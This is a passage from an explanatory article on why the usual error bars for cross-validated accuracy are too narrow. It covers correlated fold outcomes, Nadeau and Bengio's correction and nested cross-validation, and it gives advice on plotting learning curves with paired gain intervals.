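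But the outcomes aren't independent. Any two of the ten models share 96 of their 108 training cases, and every case used to test one model helps to train the other nine. An unusual training set can make all ten models worse together. For n cases in folds of m, the variance of the average is:

Var(average) = a₁/n + a₂(m−1)/n + a₃(n−m)/n

Here a₁ is the variance of one outcome, a₂ is the covariance of two outcomes in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two outcomes in different folds. The usual formula assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero. If the correlation between any two outcomes were 0.01, the variance would be 1 + 119 × 0.01 = 2.19 times as large, which is the design effect for a single cluster of 120 questions. The standard error would rise from 3.3 to 4.9 points.

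You can't simply measure this correlation from the results, because an effect shared by all ten folds raises or lowers the whole average. Within one data set, that looks the same as a better or worse model. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every kind of data.

### How far the usual error bars fall short

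Varoquaux measured the shortfall by simulating a simple classifier with an accuracy of about 75%. Each of 1,000 repetitions compared the cross-validated score with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 fresh cases. One version of cross-validation averaged 50 random splits, each with 20% of the cases for testing. A common way to get error bars is to divide the standard deviation of the 50 scores by √50, as if the splits were independent. The bars below are for 90% intervals, in points to each side:

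| Cases | Bars from the spread of 50 splits | With Nadeau and Bengio's correction | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.4 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The usual error bars are only about a quarter as long as they should be. Using more splits would shorten them further, even though it adds no new cases.

The third column uses a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, which replaces the factor 1/J for J splits with 1/J + (test cases)/(training cases). For 50 splits of 80% and 20%, the factor rises from 0.02 to 0.27, which makes the bars √13.5 ≈ 3.7 times as long. The corrected bars are nearly the right length here, except with 30 cases.

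Varoquaux also tested leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single case. With 100 cases, the usual error bars were 7.4 points, but the actual error was 10.3 points. A correlation of about 0.01 between outcomes would be enough to explain that gap. Errors were very similar for an ideal classifier that needed no training, so most of the error is ordinary question noise, which no method of splitting the data can remove.

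As a rough guide, Varoquaux suggests error bars of 15 percentage points for 30 cases, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. Half of the 642 brain imaging studies Varoquaux surveyed had 89 cases or fewer.

Errors of this size can even make accuracy appear to fall as the amount of data grows. When Varoquaux plotted published accuracies against sample size, most of the curves fell, with the highest accuracies coming from small studies. More data doesn't usually make models worse, so the pattern probably arises because small studies produce more scores that are too high by luck, and researchers are more likely to publish those. The larger studies may also have scored lower because they covered more varied patients. In one experiment on data where no method could truly beat 50%, the best of almost 50 standard analysis methods scored 52% with all twelve recording sessions and 71% with four.

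### Whose accuracy cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation tests ten models, but the team will probably use an eleventh, trained on all the data. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated score estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of that final model. If the team's training set happened to produce an unusually good model, the score wouldn't reflect that. In simulations with logistic regression, a standard classification method, the score carried only a little information about the particular model.

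This is not a drawback for a learning curve, because the curve should show the accuracy that results from a typical training set of each size. A separate test set is better for a claim about one finished model.

Confidence intervals are a problem for both purposes. Bates and colleagues simulated data with 90 cases and 1,000 measurements per case, where only four of the measurements affected the outcome. Ordinary 90% cross-validation intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. Bates and colleagues also consider Nadeau and Bengio's correction incomplete, because it depends on the sample sizes and not on the actual covariance between folds.

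Their own method, nested cross-validation, measures the error directly. It sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the other folds, and compares that estimate with the score of a model trained on those folds and tested on the held-out fold. The squared gap contains the error of the cross-validation estimate plus noise from the small held-out fold. The method subtracts the noise, calculated with the ordinary variance formula, and averages the result over many random splits.

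In a fuller version of the simulation, nested intervals were 1.5 times as wide as ordinary ones and missed 13% of the time. Intervals from a single 80/20 split were 2.2 times as wide and missed 16% of the time, partly because the target was the accuracy of a model retrained on all the data. Nested cross-validation with ten folds and 200 random splits can take 20,000 training runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a language model.

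### Draw the curve

With 120 cases, the team can test three training sizes. It divides the cases into five folds of 24, holds one out and shuffles the other 96 cases. It then trains one model on the first 24, one on the first 48 and one on all 96, and tests all three on the held-out fold. Once each fold has been held out, every case has one outcome at each training size. The team does this 20 times, with new folds, shuffles and seeds each time, for 300 training runs in total.

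As with repeated answers to one question, the team should average each case's 20 outcomes at each training-set size and calculate the standard error from the 120 averages. If the cases come from a smaller number of patients or batches, the team should keep all cases from the same patient or batch in one fold and cluster the standard error by patient or batch.

For the gains, the team subtracts each case's average at one size from its average at another. Suppose the accuracies match the formula above, at 65.0%, 77.5% and 83.8%, and the differences have standard deviations of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 across the cases, in the order of the rows below. Dividing these by √120 gives the standard errors for the following 95% intervals:

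| Training cases | Gain (points) | Paired interval | Interval widened 1.6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 48 | 12.5 | 6.2 to 18.8 | 2.5 to 22.5 |
| 48 to 96 | 6.3 | 1.8 to 10.7 | −0.9 to 13.4 |
| 24 to 96 | 18.8 | 11.6 to 25.9 | 7.3 to 30.2 |

The last column allows for the overlap between training sets, using the factor from Bates and colleagues' simulation. The right factor for a difference is unknown and may be smaller. The overall rise is clear either way, but the gain from 48 to 96 cases is uncertain.

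The chart should have two panels. The first shows accuracy at each training size, with the number of cases, repeats and seeds, and a band that includes the noise from testing on a limited sample of questions. The second shows the paired gains, which are the changes in accuracy on the same questions, with their own intervals. The second panel is needed because overlapping bands in the first don't show whether the model improved.

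Teams often use the end of the curve to decide whether to collect more data, but gains are smallest there, so detecting them takes the most test cases. Under the formula above, going from 96 to 120 training cases would add 1.25 points. If the two models disagree on 8% of cases, detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 4,000 test cases. If a curve tested with 120 cases looks flat at the end, that is therefore no evidence that more training data wouldn't help.
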